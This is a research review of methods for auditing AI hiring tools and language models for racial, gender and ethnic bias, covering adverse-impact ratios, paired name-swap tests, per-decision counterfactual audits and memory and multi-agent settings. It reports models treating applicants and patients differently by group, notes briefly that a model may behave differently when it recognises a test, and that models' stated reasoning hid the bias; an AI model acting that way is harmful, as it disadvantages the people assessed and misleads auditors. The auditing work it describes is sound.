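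The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions partly because a moderate gap is more likely to be statistically significant when a position has many applicants. The 82 flagged positions averaged about 490 applications from Black people, while the other positions tested averaged fewer than 170. Some positions with fewer applicants may have had gaps just as wide, but too few applications for the gaps to be statistically significant.

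Whether to use the corrected or the uncorrected figure is debatable. The corrected figure suits a claim about the vendor as a whole. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected figure, 17.6% of positions, may matter equally in law, because a regulator can investigate one employer at a time. That seems right if the regulator had an independent reason to look at that employer, but a regulator that searched hundreds of positions and picked the worst would still need the correction.

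Sex made little difference by itself. After correction, 17 positions had an adverse impact on women and one on men. But when the researchers combined race and sex, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women, compared with 35.43% for Black men. These figures are higher partly because each group is compared with the most successful of more groups, which is a stricter standard.

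The biggest gap in the data is race, which the log did not record for 59.83% of applicants and the researchers did not try to guess. They expect that they undercounted the harm because they missed affected people and had to skip positions with too few labels. They probably did undercount the affected applications, but the true share could be higher or lower than 10.62%, because people who decline to state their race may fare differently from those who do.

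The study doesn't show whether the models chose good employees or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well, and an employer could raise both points in its defence. It also doesn't show that the software was worse than the people it replaced. The researchers write in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a Stanford HAI summary for general readers, that such tools increase racial bias, but their data contain no human decisions on the same applicants for comparison.

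The study shows that checking a model before release isn't enough. The company tried to remove group differences from every model it built, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had this constraint. The disparities still appeared when real people applied. The study doesn't explain why, but a model that treats groups equally in its training data may not do so among the people who apply for a particular job.

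### The same people rejected everywhere

Because pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID, Bommasani and colleagues could also follow people from one employer to another. They looked for systemic rejection, in which a person applies to several positions and the models recommend against them every time. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions. If each decision had been an independent draw at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, it would have happened to about 3%. The researchers used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was still higher for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 21 people, were rejected every time.

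Part of the reason is that the company kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for any new application. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, so anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score from both.

To see whether these people had just applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers asked pymetrics to rerun its models. The models always give the same score to the same game results, so the company could score people for jobs they had never applied for. It ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models and obtained results for 939 people. Each of them got recommendations from at least 52 models.

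But nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers limited each person to models that had also assessed people who applied for the same jobs as that person, about 145 models on average. A person picking at random from these would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, 10 would be enough.

Bommasani and colleagues blame this pattern on many employers depending on one vendor. They point to an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent. But that experiment used applications that were about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. Real applicants vary in quality, so even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicant quality,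 so their data can't show how much of the overlap comes from sharing a vendor.

Systemic rejection isn't in itself discrimination. A standard bias audit would miss it because an auditor who sees only one employer's log can't tell whether other employers rejected the same person.

### What published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit that employers and vendors had published under New York's law. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

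At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. We can't tell from this figure how many tools had a real disparity, because a full audit contains 23 ratios, many of them for small groups. An earlier study of 13 reports by Wright and colleagues found that only 4% of individual ratios were below 0.8. If each ratio in a full audit had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 60% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. None of the observed low ratios came from comparing men with women as a whole. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had less than four-fifths the rate of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

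The data behind the ratios were often poor. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers usually couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain some of the same results, possibly because the auditor had pooled the employers' records. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job for 62% of the audits.

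Another 16% of the reports used test data, some of which had no clear connection to the tool. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores have the same distribution in every group, so such an audit will find equal treatment, apart from chance variation, whatever the tool does. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. The department had set no requirements for test data because it wanted to leave room for good practice to develop.

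Auditors also disagreed about the formula. The rule requires comparing each group with the most selected group, which makes 1 the highest possible impact ratio, but 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1. One audit seems to have chosen its comparison group only from categories with more than 2% of the data. Two of the tools looked for cheating, so a high selection rate was bad for applicants in those audits, not good as it normally is.

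### Working with missing group labels

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Gerchick and colleagues report that BABL AI, Brown's firm, declared that a tool had "passed" in audits where the great majority of applicants had no recorded demographic group.

An auditor can calculate how much the missing labels might matter. Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and that another 40 applicants have no recorded group. Gerchick and colleagues ask what would happen if all 40 belonged to it. If the tool had rejected all of them, the group's selection rate would be 50/140 = 0.36. If it had selected all of them, the rate would be 90/140 = 0.64. The general formula is:

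selected/(known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown)/(known + unknown)

If the most selected group has a rate of 0.55, the reported impact ratio is 0.50/0.55 = 0.91. Dividing the two bounds by 0.55 gives a range from 0.65 to 1.17, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unlabelled applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the labelled ones, the share fell to 28%.

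These bounds are wider than necessary, because the auditor usually has the log and can see which unlabelled applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 20 of the 40. At worst, the 20 it rejected all belong to the group and the 20 it selected don't, which gives a rate of 50/120 = 0.42. At best, only the 20 it selected belong to the group, and the rate is 70/120 = 0.58. This narrows the impact ratio's range to 0.76 to 1.06. The bounds are also too narrow in one respect, because they hold the comparison group's rate fixed even though some of the unlabelled people may belong to that group. The paper presents the bounds as a demonstration, not as exact limits.

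Gerchick and colleagues recommend that every audit report such a range, along with the selection rate for applicants whose group was not recorded. Both take little effort to report. If the range is wide, the deployer should collect better labels before anyone declares the tool fair.

### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

To calculate error rates, an auditor must know what the tool should have done, and usually has to rely on past human judgements in the log for this. Amsterdam had this problem with staff decisions about which welfare applications to investigate.

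Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, give a small example from hiring. A false positive here is a callback for someone who didn't merit one, so it helps the applicant. In past records, 100 younger and 100 older applicants didn't merit a callback. A model recommends 30 of the younger applicants and 20 of the older ones anyway, so the false positive rates are 30% and 20%.

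Suppose the employers who made those records had favoured younger applicants. They called back 20 younger applicants who didn't merit it, and the model recommended 15 of them. They also turned away 20 older applicants who did merit a callback, and the model recommended 15 of them. With the records corrected, the rate is 45/120 = 37.5% for younger applicants and 5/80 = 6.25% for older applicants. The correction widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 31, although the model's recommendations haven't changed.

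Sariola and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment in which economists sent real employers 40,208 fictitious résumés, comparable except for age. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones. The researchers trained models to imitate these decisions and applied a common remedy, which was to remove older applicants without callbacks from the training data until the two callback rates were equal. Judged against the employers' decisions, one of the resulting models seemed to favour older applicants by about 3 percentage points.

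They then repaired the records used to judge the model. They estimated how much age had changed each applicant's chance of a callback, then reversed the decisions that age had most likely affected until employers' callback rates were the same for both groups. Judged against the repaired records, the same model favoured younger applicants by about 4 points, and a second model, a neural network, by nearly 10.

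The repaired records are estimates, and a different method might have reversed different decisions. The researchers could justify making the callback rates equal only because the résumés were comparable by design. In an ordinary log, the groups may differ in experience or skills, so the auditor doesn't know how many past decisions were wrong or which ones.

An impact ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't use a record of who deserved to be selected. But the problem returns when an employer defends a low ratio by showing that the tool's scores predict good performance. If performance is measured by a manager's ratings, scores that match the manager's biases count as evidence for the tool. Models like pymetrics's, which learn from a client's current employees, carry a similar risk. If the client hired those employees unfairly, a model that favours people who resemble them will still look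 accurate.

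## Paired tests that change one personal detail

Auditors can't separate bias from differences between applicants using a log of real decisions, so they also run paired tests. Both versions of a case have the same qualifications, so the auditor doesn't need to know who deserved to pass. The design works for any system that takes written cases, not only hiring tools. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), for example, applies it to medical advice.

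### Building the pairs

The auditor first collects base cases that resemble the ones the system handles in use. Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs through a public records request. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, added names and other personal details to 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection. A language model can also write the cases, but invented candidates may be too good. A candidate who already gets the top score can't gain from a change of name, so the test would miss any favouritism. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, therefore told the model that wrote their résumés to give every candidate a plausible weakness, such as slightly too little experience.

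Next the auditor chooses the signal, which can be a name, a title, a pronoun, a stated trait, a language, a hobby or a school. Other details in the case must not contradict it. Gaebler and colleagues removed references to husbands, wives and ethnic background, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, picked at random. Without these changes, an application under a white man's name might have listed a women's college or a historically Black one. A program should then compare the versions to confirm that nothing else changed, as Keita and colleagues did.

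The auditor also needs to know whether the system detects the signal, because a system that misses it will show no gap. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time.

If the system compares two candidates side by side, it may favor whichever comes first. The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, with the positions swapped, and average the results. A system that always picks the first candidate then gives each version one win and one loss, which correctly shows no preference between them. If the system rates candidates one at a time, the auditor should use a fresh session for each and send the versions in random order, because otherwise a change to the model halfway through the test could look like a difference between groups. Keita and colleagues had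 to produce one group's results for one model in a second run, so they marked those results and checked whether their conclusions held without them.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report in the *Supplemental Material* to the published version of their study that ratings of the same application varied by about half a point on a five-point scale in early trials. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, reduces this variation. Tan and colleagues found that in repeated runs at a temperature of zero, one model's average score stayed exactly the same, while other models' averages still changed slightly. But an auditor of a deployed system should use the deployer's temperature, since that is what applicants face.

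Sending some versions twice without changing anything is therefore worthwhile. If a tool gives different answers for 8% of identical résumé pairs and 10% of pairs with different names, most of the differences in the second group are noise. Submitting each version several times and averaging the answers reduces the noise.

Some answers will be unusable, and the auditor has to check whether they are spread evenly across groups. In the supplement by Gaebler and colleagues, the best models almost always gave a usable rating, but an older open model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave none for about a quarter of applications. It failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. Dropping those cases would leave an unrepresentative sample of Asian applicants. In a deployed tool, a missing rating might also count as a rejection, which would make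 it part of the audit's results.

### What a name signals

A name can suggest a person's age, class, education and citizenship as well as race and gender. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested favored names that were female, more popular, more stereotypically white, or associated with older people. If the white names in an audit are more common than the Black names, popularity could explain part of the gap in results.

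Auditors can reduce this risk by using many names per group and matching the groups on age and popularity. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty full names for each combination of race and gender, then repeated their analysis with an adjustment for each name, and the gaps barely changed. This rules out a few odd names as the cause, but not something that most of a group's names have in common, such as an association with class. To test for that, an auditor needs outside information about who has the names, like the data on mothers' education that Bertrand and Mullainathan used.

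Titles can also carry extra meaning, since "Mrs." indicates that a woman is married but "Mr." doesn't indicate whether a man is. Keita and colleagues found that this difference affected salary estimates in only one of the five models they tested, GPT-3.5.

Signalling the same trait in several ways makes for a stronger check. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, pay and the law. They signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, an explicit statement, dialect, or an earlier conversation with someone from that group. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals showed racial gaps in opposite directions, with margins of error that didn't overlap. A single signal disagreed with the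 majority about the direction of the gap 32% of the time. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but they came from three separate lists, which may have given them extra weight in determining it.

One reason is that signals change more than the user's apparent race. Rewriting a question in African American English also changes its grammar and reading level, and reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that people really give and reporting each result separately. This seems right for most audits, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average across signals.

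They also found that a model can react to a signal without recognising which group it indicates. One of the three, OLMo-2, never identified users who wrote in African American English as Black when asked their race, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. Conversely, a model may link a surname with high status without this affecting its decisions, according to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026). Asking a model what it infers about an applicant helps explain a result, but it can't replace the paired test.

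Real résumés usually contain several signals at once, so Keita and colleagues gave their male and female versions different names, titles, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models, most of them now old, estimated a higher average salary for the male version, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

To find out which signal was responsible, the researchers took 300 résumés and paired a male or female name line with male-coded or female-coded descriptions in all four combinations. They tested four models, asking each to act as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name line clearly raised it in four. In those four, the name line accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. If the researchers had tested only the versions that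 combined both signals, they might have attributed the whole gap to gender when much of it came from the adjectives in the descriptions. A crossed design like this requires only two extra versions per résumé.

### How many pairs an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool pairs of résumés, one version with a man's name and one with a woman's. In 90% of pairs the tool gives both versions the same answer. In 6% only the man passes, and in 4% only the woman does, so the gap is 2 percentage points. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level is:

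n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

Here d is the share of pairs that get different answers and g is the gap. With d = 0.10 and g = 0.02, the auditor needs about 1,960 pairs.

The analysis, called McNemar's test, uses only the pairs with different answers. If only the man passes in b pairs and only the woman passes in c pairs, then z = (b − c)/√(b + c). With 1,960 pairs, the auditor would expect b to be about 118 and c about 78, which gives z = 40/14 = 2.9. Chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in 200.

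If the auditor instead compared two unrelated groups of men and women, and about half of each group passed, detecting the same 2-point gap would require about 9,800 people per group, or 19,600 applications rather than 3,920. The paired test needs fewer because strong candidates usually pass under both names and weak ones usually fail under both, so differences in quality cancel out.

Pairing reduces the required sample size less as the answers become noisier. If 30% of pairs get different answers, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 5,900 pairs. If the two answers in a pair were unrelated and half of all applications passed, half the pairs would differ. The formula would then give about 9,800 pairs, and pairing would not reduce the sample size at all. An auditor should therefore run a small pilot to estimate how often answers differ before choosing the size of the full test.

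These figures assume that each pair comes from a different base case. Ten pairs made from each of 196 résumés also add up to 1,960, but they usually contain less information, because a résumé that is sensitive to one change of name may be sensitive to the next. Keita and colleagues therefore average the results for each candidate before testing them. Because model calls are cheap, it is easy to produce a huge number of answers from a few résumés, which can make a test look more precise than it is.

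An average gap of zero can also hide bias. If only the man passes in 5% of pairs and only the woman passes in another 5%, the average gap is zero, but the name may still have changed many answers. For example, the tool may prefer men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs. An auditor can check for this by comparing how often answers differ within pairs with how often they differ when the same application is repeated, and by reporting the gap for each type of job.

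### The Texas teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues collected 1,373 applications to a Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. About 67% of these applicants were women, 45% were Black, 39% were white and 10% were Hispanic. As far as the researchers know, the district didn't use algorithms to rate applicants, so they built a simple tool that used a language model. Given the job description, résumé and interview transcript, the model wrote a summary and gave several ratings from 1 to 5, including one for whether to hire the person.

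They first calculated impact ratios on the unaltered applications, but these were too imprecise to be much use. The sample had about 80 Hispanic and 312 white applicants. If a tool passed a quarter of each group on average, chance alone could easily produce a ratio from about 0.65 to 1.5, so an auditor with a sample this size can't tell a fair tool from one that breaks the four-fifths rule.

When the researchers later tested more models, they found that almost every model had a ratio that could raise concern at some pass mark. Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its ratio at that pass mark was zero. This result may rest on a handful of white applicants, because a model that gives none of several hundred people a 5 probably gives very few to anyone. A larger sample would have made the ratio more precise, but the groups might still have differed in their qualifications.

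The paired test addressed both problems. It used eight versions of every application, so all 801 people appeared as Hispanic twice and as white twice. That gave 1,602 Hispanic applications instead of 80, with the same qualifications as the white ones. The names were chosen with a statistical model that predicts race and gender from a name, trained on a sample of 100,000 from North Carolina's public voter file. The test used the twenty names in each group with the highest predicted probability of belonging to it.

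The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Like the original eight, they slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. In the supplement, the gaps in average rating are below 0.3 standard deviations for every model, after an adjustment for individual names. The researchers plotted each gap with a 95% confidence interval that accounts for the eight versions made from each applicant. Racial gaps varied more between models than gender gaps, and Mistral's models had the smallest racial gaps in the original eight-model analysis.

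In hiring decisions, these gaps come to a few percentage points, and they were largest at the highest pass marks. A few points can matter a great deal when few people pass. A 3-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.96 if 83% of one group and 80% of another pass, but a ratio of 0.77, which is below the four-fifths threshold, if only 13% and 10% pass. The researchers' description of the gaps as "moderate" therefore fits a district that is short of teachers better than one with hundreds of applicants for each post.

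The team then tested whether the result held when they changed the prompt. They translated the instructions into another language and back to get four new wordings. They also dropped the written summary, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination, and replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time, with only modest changes in size. These checks used only GPT-3.5, so they don't show how stable the results were for the other ten models. All the variations kept roughly the same short job description, and adding realistic details about the employer can change such gaps considerably.

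The cause is unknown. The researchers suspect the later stages of training, when developers try to correct biases and might overcorrect, but they didn't test this. Testing it would have required versions of the same model from before and after that training.

### Cultural markers in anonymised résumés

Some employers remove names from résumés before screening, hoping to prevent software from discriminating. Tan and colleagues tested this approach on 18 models, using résumés without names. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write one résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, designed to suggest a man or woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian background. One Malay man's version mentioned the martial art silat and crowd control at a mosque, and one Chinese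 man's version mentioned Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers. Including the 100 originals, there were 4,100 résumés.

The models identified the traits from the markers with scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender, where 1 is perfect. They inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages, and gender from the activities and hobbies. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore did about as well on the same task, so human recruiters could probably infer these traits from anonymised résumés too.

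In the main test, a model chose between a marked résumé and the unmarked original for the same job, or declared a tie. The researchers ran each comparison twice with the positions swapped, counted a tie as half a win, and averaged the two results. These are the marked résumés' win rates, averaged over men, women and all 18 models:

| Background suggested | Jobs held mostly by men | Jobs held mostly by women | Mixed jobs |
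|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 59.2% | 63.8% | 64.8% |
| Caucasian | 58.1% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| Malay | 56.2% | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Indian | 55.6% | 60.3% | 58.0% |

Every group's résumés beat the unmarked version, which had no section on languages and interests. Tan and colleagues treat any win rate other than 50% as unfair, but a preference for fuller résumés doesn't disadvantage any of the four groups. The differences between the groups are better evidence of bias. Averaged over all the jobs, the Chinese versions won about 63% of the time and the Indian versions about 58%.

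In a second test, each model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, as a shortlisting tool might. The researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Chinese and Caucasian versions again did best overall, and men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Small differences matter here because a single point can keep someone off the shortlist. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably help. The average gap between groups grew slightly in both tests, but some models improved and others got worse, with no significant trend.

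These gaps count as bias only if the markers are irrelevant to the job. A robotics club, for instance, might be a good sign in an applicant for an engineering post. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on four models, using résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version did best with all four, though its lead over the lowest group ranged from under 1 percentage point to 13. The researchers had excluded jobs that required a particular language, but Mandarin could still be useful to an employer in a mostly Chinese city, so the test doesn't fully rule out job relevance as an explanation.

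The markers also suggest different social classes. The Caucasian versions include sailing, dressage and ice hockey, while one of the Malay women's versions lists caring for younger siblings. Some of the gap in the full test may therefore reflect apparent wealth. This may make little difference to a rejected applicant, but it matters to an auditor who has to identify what affects the tool's output.

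### From a gap to real applicants

When the two versions in a pair are identical except for the signal, and the auditor has accounted for noise and position, a consistent gap means that the signal changed the system's answers. If the signal is a woman's name, the gap is direct evidence of disparate treatment. Using the gap to estimate how many people were harmed is much harder.

Changing a name alters the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off. A tool with a clear gap in its ratings may reject almost nobody because of their name if most of a deployer's applicants are far above or below the cut-off, but even a tiny gap could decide who gets an interview if hundreds are bunched just below it. Tests also often use stronger signals than those in real life. Gaebler and colleagues chose the names that most clearly indicated race and gender, and many real names are more ambiguous.

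A test that changes only names can miss most of the harm, although the two considerations above might suggest that paired tests exaggerate it. A name-swapping test would not have found the gaps in the Singapore study, because the résumés had no names. Tan and colleagues describe their results as a measure of how vulnerable the models are, not as an estimate of real discrimination. To estimate the harm, an auditor would need the deployer's real applicants, its cut-off and the decisions that followed.

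A paired test also can't show whether the system's ratings are accurate. A tool would pass if it gave every applicant a 3, or if it gave a good teacher a 2 under every name. Gaebler and colleagues looked through some ratings informally and thought them plausible, but they didn't test whether highly rated applicants made better teachers. When two versions of an application get different ratings, the test can't show which rating is right. An employer could close the gap by raising the lower rating or by lowering the higher one. Either fix would pass the next test, but the two would lead the employer to hire different people.

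### Auditing one decision at a time

One way to get closer to real harm is to run the paired test on decisions the system has already made. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for systems that score people and apply a cut-off. The auditor divides the information about an applicant into qualifications and protected details, including close proxies. The auditor then sets the protected details to those of the favoured group, keeps the qualifications as they were, and asks the system for a new score. The difference is:

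shift = original score − score with the protected details changed

A negative shift means the protected details lowered the score. If the new score also moves the applicant across the cut-off, the auditor flags the decision. The auditor needs only two scores per person and no access to the system's internals.

Barach tried this on two public datasets common in fairness research. One contains US census records, where an income above $50,000 represented passing a job screening, and the other contains risk assessments of criminal defendants. He trained the scoring models himself, so neither test involved a deployed system. In the census data, the protected details decided the outcome for 8.0% of people. Only 0.9% failed but would have passed without those details, so in most of the flagged cases the details had helped.

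Barach reports that if reviewers check the 5% of census decisions with the largest shifts, they find 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% if they pick people by group. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because he defines a wrongly rejected person as someone who would have passed with the protected details changed, which is what the method calculates. An auditor could list all of these people without ranking anyone, and in his test data there are only about 130 of them out of 14,653. The method can't confirm that they deserved to pass, or find people who were rejected because of a proxy that the auditor had classed as a qualification.

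That second limit was large. When Barach reversed all the flagged decisions in the census data, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. The rest of the gap came from details he had labelled as qualifications, such as education and working hours, which differ between men and women. He calls this leakage from proxies. Some of the gap may be leakage, but a difference in education can also be a real difference in qualifications, and with this method the auditor has to decide which it is.

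It also produces explanations, which could help a rejected applicant challenge a decision. In Barach's example, a woman scored 28 and failed, but would have scored 66 with the protected details changed. The explanation attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, which accounts for only about 22 of the 38 points. It comes from a simplified copy of the scoring model, so it can leave out a large part of the shift. An auditor should give applicants the total shift, which comes from the real system, and treat the breakdown as approximate.

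Auditors with many decisions to check may send human reviewers only those in which the score shifts by more than a set threshold. Barach warns against reusing a threshold from one system on another, because one he tuned on one dataset transferred poorly to different data. He gives no figures for this, but his other results suggest a reason. The protected details lowered women's scores by an average of 8 points in the census data, and Black defendants' scores by only 1.2 points in the criminal justice data. A threshold of 5 points might catch many cases in the first dataset and almost none in the second, even though the smaller shifts also changed some outcomes. He recommends setting the threshold separately for each deployment, using a sample of decisions that people have already reviewed.

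## Recreating the conditions of real use

A typical paired test sends a model a short instruction and one case, then records the answer. In a deployed tool, the same model may also receive a description of the employer, a limit on how many people to accept, notes from earlier conversations and the opinions of other models. A model that treats two names alike in the short test can treat them differently with this added context. The short test may also be more lenient than real use. A deployer may accept only one applicant in ten, but if the tool passes nearly everyone in the test, pass rates can differ only slightly between groups.

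An auditor should run the system as the deployer runs it, with the same instructions, cut-off, memory and surrounding software. Realistic cases also help because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### The deployer's instructions and selection pressure

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured how much these details matter. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, varied the names to suggest different races and genders, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, which ranged from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little else, the warnings kept the difference in interview rates between Black and white candidates to about 2 percentage points at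 most.

The researchers then kept the warnings but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points. They always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Meta's description praises diversity, which might have explained the direction, but the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted those phrases for the commercial models.

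The format of the answer mattered too. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap under Meta's description disappeared. It came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. Because models don't necessarily follow such an instruction closely, an auditor who recreates selection pressure should report the share of candidates who passed as well as the gap.

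These figures are averages over the four warnings. With a single warning, some combinations of model and company produced gaps of up to 15 points. A deployer uses only one set of instructions, so its gap could be well above or below the average.

Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Searches of the other models' explanations also found no sign of bias.

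The test was still simpler than real hiring. It covered one field of work and mostly left out detailed job descriptions, and newer models have replaced the ones it used. But it shows that passing with a bare prompt is weak evidence of how the same model will behave under a deployer's prompt. Auditors should ask the deployer for the real instructions. If the deployer refuses, auditors can write several plausible versions and report the range of results.

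### Correcting the model from the inside

Because the warnings failed, Karvonen and Marks tried editing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. The researchers ran a separate set of invented cases through the model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the white and Black averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction, u, along which activations vary with race. The midpoint between the two averages along that direction is b. When the model reads a real résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with:

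v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If activations along the race direction average 4 for white cases and 2 for Black cases, the edit sets every activation to 3 along that direction and leaves its other components unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text.

They tested the edit on four open models, whose internals anyone can change. After the edit, the gaps in the realistic settings were usually below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés where the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network. Before the edit, models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit was derived from race and removed most of this gap, which suggests that the models were responding to race, though a college can also signal prestige or location.

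The side effects were small for most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

This method requires full access to the model, so deployers usually can't use it on commercial models they reach over the internet. The researchers also tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women. Someone would have to find and test a separate direction for age or disability.

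### Memory and long conversations

Some assistants store notes from conversations and consult them later, so a recruiter's remarks in March could affect an applicant in June. A test that starts with an empty memory can't detect this. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who asks an assistant 100 academic questions. In some runs, another model rewrote up to 30% of the questions to include a prejudiced remark, such as a complaint about an older colleague who couldn't cope with new software. The rewritten questions were still answerable, and the assistant stored every exchange.

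After every 20 questions, the researchers tested the assistant on a set of 3,776 scenarios, with tasks such as predicting a salary or rating how far to trust a borrower. Matched scenarios differed only in the person's group. The assistant could read its memory during the test but couldn't add to it. Auditors should take the same precaution, because otherwise the test would change the system.

The assistant gave scores from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the spread of the groups' average scores, which they call a variance although their formula gives the standard deviation. If one group averages 60 and another 40, the spread is 10. When 30% of questions contained remarks, DeepSeek-V3.1's average spread grew by 5.65 points over 80 questions with a memory system called Mem0. Its scores before any conversation imply a starting spread of about 7, so the spread grew by more than three quarters.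 With two other memory systems, it grew by only 2.31 and 1.72 points. For Claude Haiku 3, the increase ranged from 0.23 to 2.43 points. The deployer chooses the memory software, so testing the model alone can miss a large effect on the spread.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether prejudice about one trait affects decisions about others. When they injected only one kind of remark, bias in the other areas grew in about 70% of comparisons. Random drift would produce growth in about half, so some bias seems to spill over, though remarks about age often reduced the other biases.

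The experiment shows what can happen with a prejudiced user, but not how often it happens. Few people would make such a remark in three out of ten questions, and some of the remarks were overt. An auditor with the deployer's cooperation could copy the memories of real users, then run the same paired test with and without them. If the memories are the problem, a standing instruction to ignore prejudice may not be enough, since it had little effect in this experiment. Having a capable second model label biased memories cut the growth roughly in half.

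### Several models working together

Deployers increasingly have several models discuss a decision, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias. They made five versions of each of 120 real cases from an emergency department database. The versions differed only in whether the text called the patient white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or didn't mention race.

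Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first assessed the patient separately, then revised their answers twice after seeing answers from other copies. A final call to the model combined the five answers into one decision. In some teams every copy saw all the others' answers, and in others the copies were connected in a ring, in a chain or through a central hub. With five models and four arrangements, there were 20 teams. The main decision was how urgently to treat the patient, on a standard scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

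Before any discussion, switching the patient's race from white to Black changed the urgency level in 6% to 11% of readings, depending on the model. Changes that gave the Black version more urgent care outnumbered those that gave it less urgent care, by ratios of about 2.4 to 1 to 9 to 1. After discussion, all 20 teams still treated the Black versions as more urgent than the white ones on average. The gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, equivalent to moving 2 to 7 patients in every 100 up one level. Nearly all the teams also treated the Hispanic and Asian versions as more urgent than the white ones.

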